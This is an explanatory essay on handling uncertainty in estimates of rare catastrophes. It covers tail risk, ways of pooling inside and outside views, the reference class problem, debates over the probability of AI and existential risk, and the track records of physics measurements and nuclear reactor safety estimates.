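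Taleb and Cirillo call a tail fat if it is thicker than a normal distribution's, but Weitzman calls it fat only if it falls more slowly than exponentially. A tree of errors with a finite number of layers never produces a fat tail in Weitzman's sense, because far enough out its tail falls as fast as that of the widest normal distribution in the mixture. Errors on errors can therefore raise an extreme risk enormously without producing the infinity in the dismal theorem.

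*The Regress of Uncertainty and the Forecasting Paradox* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2025) restates the argument, concluding that doubt "inevitably thickens statistical tails" and that the future is "structurally more extreme than the past". It describes consequences for risk management, scientific modelling and AI safety. The claim is reasonable as a rule for forecasts, which should be wider than past data if the spread is in doubt, but it goes too far as a claim about the world. If the plant's spread really is 1 bar, the engineers' doubt about it will not make the vessel burst more often.

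### Whether the regress ends

The endless regress in Savage's objection is harmless for the probability of a single event, as long as each new doubt leaves the average of that probability unchanged. But a new layer of doubt about the spread can raise the probability of a burst even if the average spread stays the same, because that probability is convex in the spread.

How much this doubt raises the probability depends on what an error on an error means. In the tree, each layer multiplies the whole spread by another factor, as though someone had made another independent mistake about it. But doubt about a 20 percent error rate would more naturally mean that the rate could be 16 or 24 percent, which would make the spread 0.76, 0.84, 1.16 or 1.24 bar. Taleb uses this version for two layers, then switches to the multiplying tree for the general case.

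With a 20 percent error rate in every layer, the multiplying tree raises the plant's chance of a burst about 27 times after one layer, 225 times after two and 840 times after three. If each error applies only to the previous error rate, the increases are about 27, 31 and 31 times. The variance then approaches σ²/(1 − ε²), about 4 percent above the original, and the spread never exceeds 1.25 bar. The regress converges even though the error rate never shrinks. Doubting each error rate in turn is therefore not enough to produce the explosion that Taleb and Cirillo describe, which requires endless new mistakes about the spread itself.

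They let an analyst stop adding layers of doubt, provided the analyst declares the stopping point to be a subjective choice that statistics cannot justify. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) repeats this condition. The condition is fair because an analyst who gives a single spread without comment has also stopped, at layer zero, and readers may mistake the spread for a measured fact.

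To decide how many layers of uncertainty to include, the plant's engineers can add one more and see whether the answer changes enough to affect the councillor's decision. They need a test like this because a declaration does not tell them where to stop. If they doubt only the size of their error, they can stop after one or two layers. If they think the spread may contain several independent mistakes, such as a faulty gauge and an unrepresentative set of years, they need a layer for each mistake they can name.

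## Weighing the inside view against the outside view

The councillor has two estimates of the same risk, one from the engineers' diagram and one from the record of other new plants. So far she has combined them using weights she made up. Both the weights and the formula she puts them into greatly affect the result.

The inside and outside views can be far apart. An analyst who works through the ways a new technology could cause a global catastrophe this century might estimate the probability at 20 percent, while the record of comparable technologies suggests 0.1 percent. If the analyst trusts the record more, they might give the inside view a weight of 0.3 and the outside view 0.7.

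### Two ways to average

Linear pooling multiplies each probability by its weight and adds the results:

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 6.1%

For log-odds pooling, the method Bates used, the analyst needs the odds, which are 1 to 4 for 20 percent and 1 to 999 for 0.1 percent. Averaging their logarithms with the same weights amounts to raising each of the odds to the power of its weight and multiplying:

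(1/4)^0.3 × (1/999)^0.7 = about 1/191

Odds of 1 to 191 correspond to a probability of 0.52 percent. From the same inputs, the two rules give answers that differ by a factor of nearly twelve.

| Weight on the inside view | Linear pooling | Log-odds pooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 0.17% |
| 0.3 | 6.1% | 0.52% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.6% |
| 0.75 | 15% | 5.9% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 13% |
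| 1 | 20% | 20% |

Linear pooling is the right rule if the weight on a view is the probability that the view is correct. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the analyst's argument is sound, and a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe if it isn't. The formula for flawed arguments then gives the same sum as linear pooling, with the outside view's estimate as the fallback probability. On this reading, the answer can't fall below 0.3 × 20 percent, or 6 percent, however low the outside view's estimate is.

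Log-odds pooling has no such floor. If the record suggested one in a billion, linear pooling would still give 6 percent, but log-odds pooling would give about one in three million. If the outside view were exactly zero, log-odds pooling would give zero. This sensitivity to extreme estimates is a serious defect when either estimate may be overconfident.

Log-odds pooling looks more reasonable if one starts from the outside view's odds of 1 to 999 and treats the inside analysis as evidence. To raise the odds to 1 to 4, the evidence has to multiply them by about 250. An analyst who only partly trusts the evidence, giving it a weight of 0.3, multiplies the odds by 250^0.3, or about 5. This resembles Kahneman's advice to start from a baseline and adjust it.

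Log-odds pooling also gives the same answer whether the analyst updates the two views on new evidence before or after pooling them. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't multiplies any odds by ten. After such evidence, the log-odds answer rises to 5 percent in either order. Linear pooling gives 22 percent if the analyst updates first and 39 percent if the analyst pools first.

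That discrepancy disappears if the analyst also updates the weight. The new evidence was nearly 2.8 times as likely on the inside view as on the outside view, so the inside view's weight should rise from 0.3 to 0.54. Both orders then give 39 percent. The objection to linear pooling therefore applies only to analysts who keep their weights fixed.

Statisticians face a similar problem when they have beliefs about both a model's inputs and its output, because their beliefs about the inputs may imply a different output from the one they expected. A reader's comment on *How much do you believe your results*, a forum post about noisy measurements, recommends Bayesian melding, which Poole and Raftery described in 2000. This method combines the two sets of beliefs by logarithmic pooling, which is the same as log-odds pooling for an event that either happens or doesn't.

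An analyst who suspects that the inside argument is worthless, perhaps because a premise is false, should average the probabilities linearly. Log-odds pooling is better for an analyst who thinks the argument contains real evidence but exaggerates its strength. For a catastrophe without precedent, it is usually at least as reasonable to suspect that the argument is worthless as that it is exaggerated, so an analyst who reports only 0.52 percent has probably left out most of the risk.

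### When the weight itself is in doubt

The weight of 0.3 is a guess. Suppose the analyst thinks the inside view is equally likely to deserve a weight of 0 or 0.6. Linear pooling gives 0.1 percent in the first case and 12 percent in the second, and the mean is still 6.1 percent. The pooled estimate is linear in the weight, so only the average weight affects the mean.

Log-odds pooling gives 0.1 percent in the first case and 2.7 percent in the second. Their mean is 1.4 percent, compared with 0.52 percent when the weight was known to be 0.3. Each extra 0.1 of weight multiplies the odds by about 1.7, so the probability rises faster at higher weights. Uncertainty about the weight therefore raises the estimate, just as uncertainty about the spread raised the chance of a burst vessel.

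More extreme doubt about the weight raises the estimate further. If the right weight is either 0 or 1, with a 30 percent chance that it is 1, the mean of the two log-odds answers is 0.3 × 20 percent plus 0.7 × 0.1 percent, or 6.1 percent. Averaging log-odds answers in this way therefore gives the same result as linear pooling when the analyst thinks that one view deserves all the trust but doesn't know which. With an average weight of 0.3, every other state of doubt about the weight gives an answer between 0.52 and 6.1 percent.

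Some people can't settle on how much weight to give each view. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* puts the chance of permanent catastrophic harm from AI, if AI reaches human level within 10 to 40 years, "somewhere between 0.1% and 95%". The author's view of the arguments changes with whatever they last read, which is a reason to defer to experts. But the experts disagree, those who work on AI safety chose the field because they were worried, and many sceptics haven't considered the arguments carefully.

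A decision maker can't get a single probability from a range like this without some statement of how credible each end is. If someone treated the two ends as equally credible estimates, linear pooling would give 48 percent and log-odds pooling 12 percent, but the author didn't say that they were equally credible.

### Weighting by precision

In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a way to derive the weight. He was arguing against donors who rank charities by a rough calculation of how much good each dollar does, without considering how rough it is.

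His simplest example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. The website BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average score of 3.66. Under that formula, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70. As reviews accumulate, the score moves from the reference class average toward the restaurant's own average.

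A risk estimate has no number of reviews, so Karnofsky uses the size of the likely error instead. The outside view supplies a *prior*, a bell curve centred on what is normal for such cases. The inside view supplies an estimate with its own bell curve of error. If the errors are independent, the rules of probability give a combined estimate in which each view's weight is proportional to its *precision*, which is one divided by its variance:

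combined estimate = (prior mean × prior precision + inside estimate × its precision) ÷ (sum of the two precisions)

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the inside estimate is 10. If the inside estimate also has a standard deviation of 1, the combined estimate is 5. If the inside estimate has a standard deviation of 10 instead, the weight on it is about 1 percent and the combined estimate is about 0.1.

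Karnofsky applied this formula to *Pascal's mugging*, a puzzle in which a stranger demands money and threatens to harm a vast number of people if refused. If paying has a claimed value of X, and the error in that claim is also about X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which shrinks as X grows. Simply multiplying X by a 0.01 percent chance that the threat is real gives a value that grows without limit. Karnofsky warned that such discounts look cautious but can be far too small.

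Karnofsky had criticised Toby Ord's paper on flawed arguments for using a discount of this kind, and Ord replied in the comments. He agreed that estimates should move towards a prior, and that less reliable estimates should move further. But he denied that the right prior for the mugger, or for the cases in his paper, is normal or log-normal. The disappearing value of X depends on the normal curve's thin tails, and a prior with an uncertain spread has fatter tails. Ord seems right that the choice of shape needs a defence, though he did not propose a different shape in that exchange.

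The spread of the prior matters just as much. Another commenter, David Barry, worked out what GiveWell and a rival organisation, Giving What We Can, might expect from charities that treat schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. He assumed that a charity with a published estimate of $100 per life saved was among the best 5 percent of such charities. Neither group had measured how widely these charities vary in cost-effectiveness. If the middle 95 percent differ by a factor of 10,000, the typical charity saves a life for about $4,500, but if they differ by a factor of only 10, the figure is about $260.

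Karnofsky acknowledged that people can rarely put reasonable numbers on the prior or the error. He preferred to state an intuition openly and let others criticise it, because he thought that his intuition drew on many reference classes at once and that a formula would leave out most of that information. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) rejects Bayesian adjustment as a cure for unreliable estimates, on the grounds that it is a wrong-way reduction, which replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is even harder to solve. The criticism is fair where nobody can justify a prior, but it also applies to intuition, because a gut feeling about how far to discount an estimate relies on an implicit prior.

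GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that a less well-supported estimate should get less weight even after someone has tried to make the Bayesian adjustment. If the adjustment was complete, reducing the weight again counts the same doubt twice. People seldom know whether it was complete, and when they don't, some further reduction is reasonable, though no formula gives its size.

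### What the gap between the views reveals

With precision weighting, the disagreement between the two views can also change the weight. Both views estimate the probability one would hold with much better information. Suppose this probability is expressed as a power of ten, so that −3 means 0.1 percent, and the outside view is centred on −3 with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the inside estimate is −1, or 10 percent, and that its error has a standard deviation of either 0.5 or 2, which seemed equally likely before anyone saw the estimate.

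If the inside view's error is 0.5, its precision is 4, compared with 1 for the outside view. It gets a weight of 0.8, and the combined estimate is −1.4, or 4 percent. If the error is 2, the inside view's precision is 0.25, its weight is 0.2, and the combined estimate is −2.6, or 0.25 percent.

The two estimates are 2 units apart. If the inside error is 0.5, the variance of the gap is 1² + 0.5², or 1.25, and a gap of 2 is rather surprising. If the error is 2, the variance is 5 and the gap is unremarkable. The probability density of a gap d is proportional to exp(−d²/2V)/√V, where V is the variance:

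- error of 0.5: exp(−1.6)/√1.25 = 0.181
- error of 2: exp(−0.4)/√5 = 0.300

The probability of the larger error is therefore 0.300/(0.181 + 0.300), or 62 percent. If the two views had agreed exactly, it would have been 33 percent, because close agreement is more likely when the error is small. The inside view's average weight is 0.43 given the gap between the views, and would have been 0.60 with no gap.

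An inside estimate further from the outside view can be so much less trustworthy that it has no extra effect on the result. If the analyst had argued for 32 percent instead of 10, the gap would be 2.5 units and the probability of the larger error would be 77 percent. The average of the combined estimates, weighted by the probability of each error, is −2.15, or 0.71 percent, whether the analyst argues for 10 percent or 32.

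That 0.71 percent is a typical value on the logarithmic scale. Someone placing a bet needs the ordinary mean of the possible probabilities. For an inside estimate of 10 percent, that mean is between 3.5 and 4 percent, depending on how one treats the part of the curve above 100 percent.

This calculation takes the outside view's spread as known. If the analyst instead knew that the inside error was 1 but was unsure whether the outside spread was 0.5 or 2, the same arithmetic would give a 62 percent chance that it was 2. The inside view's average weight would then be 0.57. A large gap between the two views shows that at least one of them is probably less precise than it looked, but the analyst needs some other reason to decide which.

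Independent support would be one reason to give the inside view more weight. Karnofsky gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. If four independent estimates each have an error of 2, their average has an error of 1, which would raise the inside view's weight from 0.2 to 0.5. Four versions of the same argument would hardly raise it.

### Choosing the reference class

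The outside view's figure of 0.1 percent came from a class of technologies that somebody had to judge comparable. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) describes the general problem that people can classify the same event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification.

A puzzle about a rodeo, which goes back to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of reference class. In a later version, 1,000 people attend but only ten of them paid. Ten of the attendees are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is both a former Boy Scout and a Canadian. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 percent based on the whole crowd, 10 percent based on the scouts and 33 percent based on the Canadians. The natural rule of using the narrowest class gives no estimate here,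 because Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout at the rodeo.

Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects every account of probability that gives real guidance, including accounts on which probabilities are degrees of belief. Philosophers usually treat it as a problem for those who define probability as a frequency. People who may believe whatever they like avoid the problem, but their probabilities give them no reason to act one way or another. If evidence has to constrain their beliefs, they must decide which class of cases the evidence should come from.

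Hájek's solution is partly to treat every probability as conditional. The chance that Alfred sneaked in given that he is Canadian doesn't conflict with the chance given that he was a scout. Hájek concedes that one still has to choose which condition to act on in practice. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller had suggested that doctors should treat the probability for a single patient as a degree of belief. Devanesan replies that the real problem is deciding which objective considerations should shape that belief.

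People who make many predictions can test two methods against each other, but nobody can do this for a single catastrophe. An insurer with two methods for predicting deaths, for example, can find the customers about whom the methods disagree and count how many of them die. If the disagreement is large, the count will show that at least one method is wrong.

An analyst can still include several reference classes and see how much they change the estimate. Suppose half of the outside view's weight in the original example goes to a second class, in which the frequency is 2 percent. The linear pooling estimate rises only from 6.1 to 6.7 percent, because most of it comes from the inside view. The log-odds estimate nearly triples, from 0.52 to 1.5 percent. Anyone who uses log-odds pooling therefore needs to defend the choice of class especially carefully.

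### When an outside view may overrule an argument

Some people would give the inside view no weight in such cases. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), part of his long dispute with the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive. One forum user had dismissed the idea of a sudden explosion in machine intelligence because it belonged to the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, and he claimed that no belief in that class had ever come true.

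Hanson used a different reference class, the times when growth had suddenly become faster, and reached a different conclusion. By his figures, animal brains had doubled in size every 34 million years, the human population had doubled every 230,000 years under hunting and every 860 years under farming, and the industrial economy was doubling about every 15 years. He extrapolated that the next era would have a doubling time of one or two weeks. He also warned readers to expect excuses for treating the next change as an exception, since people like to show off inside knowledge.

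Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". He could group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the start of human design, and conclude that forecasts of gradual change would look absurdly cautious. After the event, everyone would be able to name a class it had resembled.

His main argument concerns the evidence that outside views work. In one experiment, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while others expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days early but finished one day early, as they said they usually had in the past. It makes sense for such students to predict from when they finished before and ignore the new plan, because each essay is much like the many they have already written.

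Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for predicting when students will finish their essays. He denies that this supports a rule to stop considering arguments about AI, because AI's supposed precedents differ as much from one another as they do from AI. He proposes listing the past events without the label "outside view" and seeing how much they imply about the future event. He is willing to make only weak, qualitative predictions from causal reasoning about AI, and he regards these as very different from a student's promise to finish by a certain day.

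Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had never claimed that a single projection settled the matter. He sees a continuum between the two views. Outside views use surface features whose value is widely known, while inside views use more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. He cares about how well grounded the concepts are, and he doubted concepts such as "self-improving". Another commenter pointed out that someone can predict that an argument will be weak without trying to stop anybody from making it.

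Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to end discussion, but said that the warning about excuses made further argument look like vanity. He added that people often search for a reference class that supports a conclusion they have already reached. His example was Hanson's use of past contacts between peoples to predict contact with aliens. One could just as well use the same history to argue that contacts become more peaceful as technology improves.

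Yudkowsky and Hanson are each right about a different thing. Yudkowsky's point limits how precise an outside view can be. Hanson's list provides only three ratios between successive doubling times, roughly 150, 270 and 60. Dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by each ratio gives a range of three weeks to three months, and Hanson's own estimate is shorter than all three results. The items on the list also measure different things (brains, people and economic output), which may not behave the same way. A prior from this reference class should therefore be wide, so even a fairly rough inside view can move it.

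Hanson's point similarly limits the inside view, because a long chain of reasoning with untested concepts needs a wide margin of error, whether or not anyone has found a reference class. An outside view can overrule an inside-view argument only when it is much more precise, which requires many similar cases. When both are imprecise, neither is grounds for dismissing the other.

An analyst can also use records inside the causal analysis instead of pooling two final answers. The plant's engineers could estimate a vessel's failure rate from the records of thousands of ordinary vessels, which are good evidence for it, and use their diagram only to work out how the failures combine. This doesn't cover the chance that the diagram itself is wrong. To estimate that chance, the councillor still needs the record of the wider class that the plant belongs to.

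### An AI risk model with adjustable weights

The Analytica model of AI risk lets users set the weights of the inside and outside views with sliders. Its inside view is Carlsmith's six-step argument. Users can enter their own probabilities for the steps and choose how much to trust each expert who reviewed the argument. For the outside view, they rate how strongly general considerations support the risk, on a scale from 0 (no risk) to 1 (certain catastrophe).

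The outside view as a whole has a fixed weight of 1, and users choose the inside view's weight relative to it. A weight of 3 makes Carlsmith's argument count three times as much as everything else, giving it 0.75 of the total weight. If the inside-view estimate were 20 percent and the outside-view estimate 0.1 percent, the combined estimate would be 15 percent by linear pooling and 5.9 percent by log-odds pooling. Participants in a later workshop on the model recommended giving outside considerations more weight than the default setting did, and suggested a ratio of one to one.

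The modelers considered five outside comparisons. Three are the track records of warnings about human extinction, of forecasts about the distant future, and of predictions that some technology would transform society. The fourth compares AI to a new species that displaces an existing one. The fifth is the general improbability that this century is the most important in history. Only the three track records come close to the narrow sense of an outside view, and even these yield no agreed frequency of catastrophe. The species comparison is an analogy, and it suggests a high risk, while most of the others suggest a low one.

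The record of extinction warnings can also make them seem less reliable as a class than they were. A warning often describes what will happen if nobody acts, and people may then act. If they prevent the catastrophe, the warning looks like a failed prediction in the record.

The authors admit that it seems "pretty much impossible" to merge the two views in any deep way, and they present the weights as a first attempt. Two people who disagree can use the sliders to see whether they differ over a step in the argument or over how much to trust such arguments. The sliders offer no basis for choosing one setting over another, so a precise result from the model can still rest on an arbitrary weight.

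### Spreading credence over methods

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks we can reach a useful conclusion without settling the weights. He calls himself agnostic about the risk this century of a global existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Someone could estimate this risk from the fact that humanity has never wiped itself out, or from the absence of visible alien civilisations, which may mean that intelligent species tend to destroy themselves. They could also defer to experts on each danger or judge the arguments directly.

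Chappell is unsure which method is best, so he spreads his credence over all of them. Some credible methods give a disturbingly high risk, and he can't confidently rule them out. He concludes that any estimate from roughly 0.1 to 5 percent is reasonable, and leans towards 1 percent. He calls these "basically made-up numbers", but argues that the case for taking the risk seriously is robust, because no single objection would defeat every method. An argument might lower his estimate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but he can't easily imagine one that would leave nothing to worry about.

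This is linear pooling. If one method gives 20 percent and the rest give almost nothing, Chappell's range implies a weight of between 0.5 and 25 percent on the first method. If that weight is 5 percent and the other methods give 0.1 percent, linear pooling gives 1.1 percent, but log-odds pooling gives only 0.13 percent. His conclusion therefore depends on reading each weight as the chance that a method is right, which seems to be what he means.

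In a companion argument, Chappell claims that even a 1 percent credence in a model with enormous stakes makes the expected stakes enormous. The philosopher David Thorstad calls this kind of reply the "nontrivial probability gambit". Thorstad's main target is the *time of perils* hypothesis, according to which existential risk is high now but will soon become very low and stay that way. Many arguments that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important depend on this hypothesis, because saving humanity from one danger achieves less if another soon follows.

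Thorstad breaks the hypothesis into three strong claims: the risk is perhaps 10 to 20 percent this century, it will drop by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and it will stay low without exception for a million years or more. He thinks each claim is implausible at the outset and nobody has offered enough evidence to change this. If he is right, assigning the claims a joint probability of 1 percent is a substantial assertion that modesty does not justify.

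His general reason is that anyone can invent high-stakes hypotheses. He imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless detailed stories about the distant future and most of them exclude one another, so nearly all must have tiny probabilities. He adds that repeating the move quickly lowers the overall probability. Six independent claims at 1 percent each have a one in a trillion chance of all being true.

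Chappell answered that Thorstad had misread him. His point was that showing a hypothesis is probably false doesn't show that its probability is negligible, and he had not offered 1 percent as a finding. He also rejected the idea that only one party has to defend its starting point, since reasonable people disagree about what is implausible before any argument. He added that declining to give a number in effect gives the possibility no weight.

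Other readers challenged both positions. One argued that the time of carols is a poor comparison because it is far more specific than the time of perils, and because people generally want to survive and may work to reduce the risk. Another replied to Chappell that one large positive term doesn't determine an expected value, since many moderate negative terms could cancel it.

A third reader gave an example of how generous minimum weights can go wrong. Suppose seven-year-olds are asked whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, the 20th or the 200th power of distance, and 60 percent choose the 2nd while 20 percent choose each of the others. The average power is 45. If someone reduces the weight on each wrong answer to about 3 percent, the average is still about 9, when the right answer is 2. The children's votes are not evidence about gravity, and an absurd option can still distort the average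 because it is so extreme.

Thorstad's objection is strong against the time of perils, which is a conjunction of detailed claims about an immense period. It is weaker against the range of 0.1 to 5 percent. A catastrophe this century could happen in many ways, so the argument from countless competing stories doesn't by itself make its probability negligible. To put that probability below one in a million, someone would have to assign a weight of less than one in 200,000 to a method that yields 20 percent, and they would also need evidence to be so confident that the method is wrong.

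But Chappell's argument can't establish the range either. It rules out only near-certainty that every alarming method is mistaken. The estimate could still be 0.1 or 5 percent, depending on the weight given to the alarming methods, which can differ by a factor of fifty. Thorstad's demand for evidence applies to that weight, and some of the evidence would have to come from outside the case, from how often arguments of the same kind have turned out to be right.

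## What past errors show about trust in estimates

In some fields, people have published thousands of estimates with margins of error and later learned the right answers. These records show how often careful estimates miss by more than their stated margins, and so how much to trust new ones. Retractions gave a rough estimate of how often arguments are flawed. Physics provides a better test because physicists state their uncertainty in numbers and measure the same quantities repeatedly.

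### Physical constants

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, reviewed past measured and recommended values for constants such as the speed of light. If the errors follow a normal distribution, only 2 percent of later, much more precise results should fall more than 2.3 standard errors from the old value. They called the share that actually did the *surprise index*. It was 7 percent for 306 estimates of the properties of particles. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, it ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14 percent.

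The change in the estimated mass of the electron is a typical surprise. In 1961 the recommended value was 0.510976 MeV/c², with a standard error of 0.000007. By 1990 it was 0.510999, which is 3.3 of the old standard errors away. If the 1961 standard error had been right, the chance of a miss that large would have been about one in a thousand.

Taking more readings doesn't correct this kind of mistake. For the first five years of LEP, a particle collider near Geneva, nobody considered that local trains might affect its measurements of the mass of the Z boson. Current leaking from an electric railway was flowing through the collider's beam pipe and disturbing its magnetic field. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) gives this as an example of an error that no one could have included in the error budget.

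Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured independently at least five times. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by their combined standard error.

| Type of measurement | Pairs more than 2 standard errors apart | Pairs more than 5 apart | Standard errors needed to cover 95% of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |
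| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |

The table includes only seven physical constants, and one of them, Newton's gravitational constant, accounts for much of the disagreement. Even so, the importance of these constants evidently didn't guarantee realistic error margins. In the comparisons between laboratories, many teams measured the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected value or one another's results. Their margins were the least realistic of all, even though they had no favoured answer to defend and weren't trying to impress a journal.

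Bailey also found that physics measurements agree better when they are published around the same time than when they are published decades apart. Physicists working at the same time either share methods or adjust to what others have found. Close agreement among current experts is therefore poor evidence that they are right, which was the councillor's worry about five engineers from the same school.

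### Widening a margin by its track record

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, used records of past errors to derive a correction for uncertainty estimates. He compared 340 pairs of old and recent measurements from three areas of nuclear and particle physics, treating the recent values, which were at least four times as precise, as the truth. Between 15 and 30 percent of the old values were more than two standard errors off, compared with 5 percent under a normal distribution. About 5 percent were more than four standard errors off, compared with about 6 in 100,000 under a normal distribution. He found a similar pattern in some 200 repeat measurements of uranium in soil around a former weapons plant in Ohio.

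Forecasts did much worse. Shlyakhter looked at the United Nations' 1973 projections of national populations in 1985, and at projections of 1990 energy use that the US government made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. The 1987 projections were closer to the truth than those from 1983, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so the truth fell outside them about as often.

His correction assumes that the real spread of errors is t times the stated spread. The amount by which t exceeds 1 is unknown and follows the right half of a bell curve with standard deviation u. If u is 0, the stated margins are correct. Averaging over all values of t gives the chance S(x) of missing by more than x stated standard deviations. For u of at least 1 and x of at least 3, it is roughly:

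S(x) ≈ exp(−x/(0.7u + 0.6))

Doubt about the spread again widens the margin, but here the amount of doubt is estimated from data. Physical and environmental measurements fit a u of about 1, and the population and energy projections fit a u of about 3. To cover 95 percent of outcomes, the margin must be 3.8 standard deviations when u is 1 and about 8.1 when u is 3, instead of the usual 1.96.

Suppose the plant's engineers put the annual chance of a leak at one in a million, with a standard deviation of a factor of 3. Their 95 percent range runs from about one in 8.6 million to 8.6 in a million. If they are as overconfident as physicists, the range should run from one in 65 million to 65 in a million. If they are as overconfident as energy forecasters, its upper end should be about 0.7 percent a year, or one leak in 140 years.

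The widening also changes the probability the councillor should bet on, which is the average of the possible probabilities. This average rises from about 1.8 in a million with the engineers' own margin to about 50 in a million with u at 1. Nearly three quarters of the higher figure comes from the 5 percent chance that the real spread is at least three times the stated one.

The same correction can lower an estimate that is already high. The variance of the error is about 3.6 times what the margin implies when u is 1, and about 15 times when u is 3, so an estimate weighted by its precision should get correspondingly less weight. In the earlier example, an inside view of 10 percent with a small stated error had a weight of 0.8 against an outside view of 0.1 percent, which gave a combined estimate of 4 percent. A u of 1 lowers the weight to 0.53 and the combined estimate to 1.1 percent. A u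 of 3 lowers the weight to 0.21 and the combined estimate to 0.27 percent.

The correction may be too small. To exclude major blunders, Shlyakhter left out every case that missed by ten or more standard deviations, which left only 114 of the 164 countries in the population data. Those blunders are the most relevant part of the record for an analyst of catastrophes. With u at 1, his curve puts the chance of a miss of more than ten standard deviations at about 1 in 5,000, whereas Bailey found disagreements that large in 4 to 9 of every 1,000 pairs in particle and nuclear physics. The two agree closely on the 95 percent range, so the correction is more trustworthy for ordinary errors than for extreme ones.

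An analyst also has to decide which past errors are relevant to the new estimate, which is a form of the reference class problem. Shlyakhter concedes that usually "only partially relevant historical databases" exist. He recommends applying the factor openly, after a standard analysis, so that anyone who disagrees can remove it. This also helps avoid counting the same uncertainty twice when the engineers have already widened their own range.

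### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear power provides estimates of rare disasters and enough accidents to compare them with. In 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million a year, reasoning that three major subsystems would each fail only once in a hundred years. A 1957 government study had reached a similar figure by polling experts, while admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact probability, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

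The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually called WASH-1400, traced the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core and estimated the total chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The committee also objected that the summary ignored the uncertainty in the probabilities. The NRC accepted the criticism and told its staff to use such methods with caution. About two months later, in March 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after the kind of small leak and operator error that WASH-1400 had foreseen.

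In defending WASH-1400, the nuclear industry seems to have conceded more than it intended. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. A later paper, *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), concluded from operating experience that the study's core-melt figure could not be an underestimate. One of the paper's three data sets included the reactors on US Navy ships.

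By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) counts eight reactors whose cores had at least partly melted, including three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about one core melt per 1,900 reactor-years, roughly ten times the rate estimated in WASH-1400. Manufacturers quoted rates hundreds or thousands of times lower than this for three new designs offered to India, ranging from 1 to 7 per ten million reactor-years.

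Raju asks how probable it is, given this record, that the true rate is as low as a manufacturer claims. He begins by treating every rate as equally likely, and assumes that accidents occur independently at a constant rate. If T is the number of reactor-years, n the number of accidents and r the claimed rate, then for small r the probability that the true rate is r or lower is about:

(rT)ⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!

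For the French company Areva's reactor design, r is 7.08 in ten million and rT is about 0.011, which gives a probability of 5 in 10²⁴. Counting Fukushima as one accident instead of three raises the probability to 3 in 10¹⁸.

Nobody should be that confident in a conclusion that rests on a simple model, for the reason Ord and colleagues gave, and Raju warns against reading the figures as precise. One obvious weakness is that the accidents happened at older reactors, so he repeats the calculation with a rate that falls as the industry gains experience. The probability for Areva's design is still only 3 in 10¹⁶. But he also assumes that safety has improved by at most a factor of 50 since the first commercial reactors, while Areva claims its reactor is more than 700 times safer than the historical average. That assumption almost rules out such a reactor, which accounts for much of the result,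 so the accidents are weaker evidence against Areva's claim than the tiny probability suggests.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues at the US nuclear regulator (2016) list estimates based on accident counts that range from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000 per reactor-year. The highest comes from counting only certain boiling-water reactors and treating the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent. They object that every such estimate treats reactors of different designs, on different sites and from different decades as interchangeable. Even among American boiling-water reactors, risk models give core-damage rates that differ by a factor of twenty.

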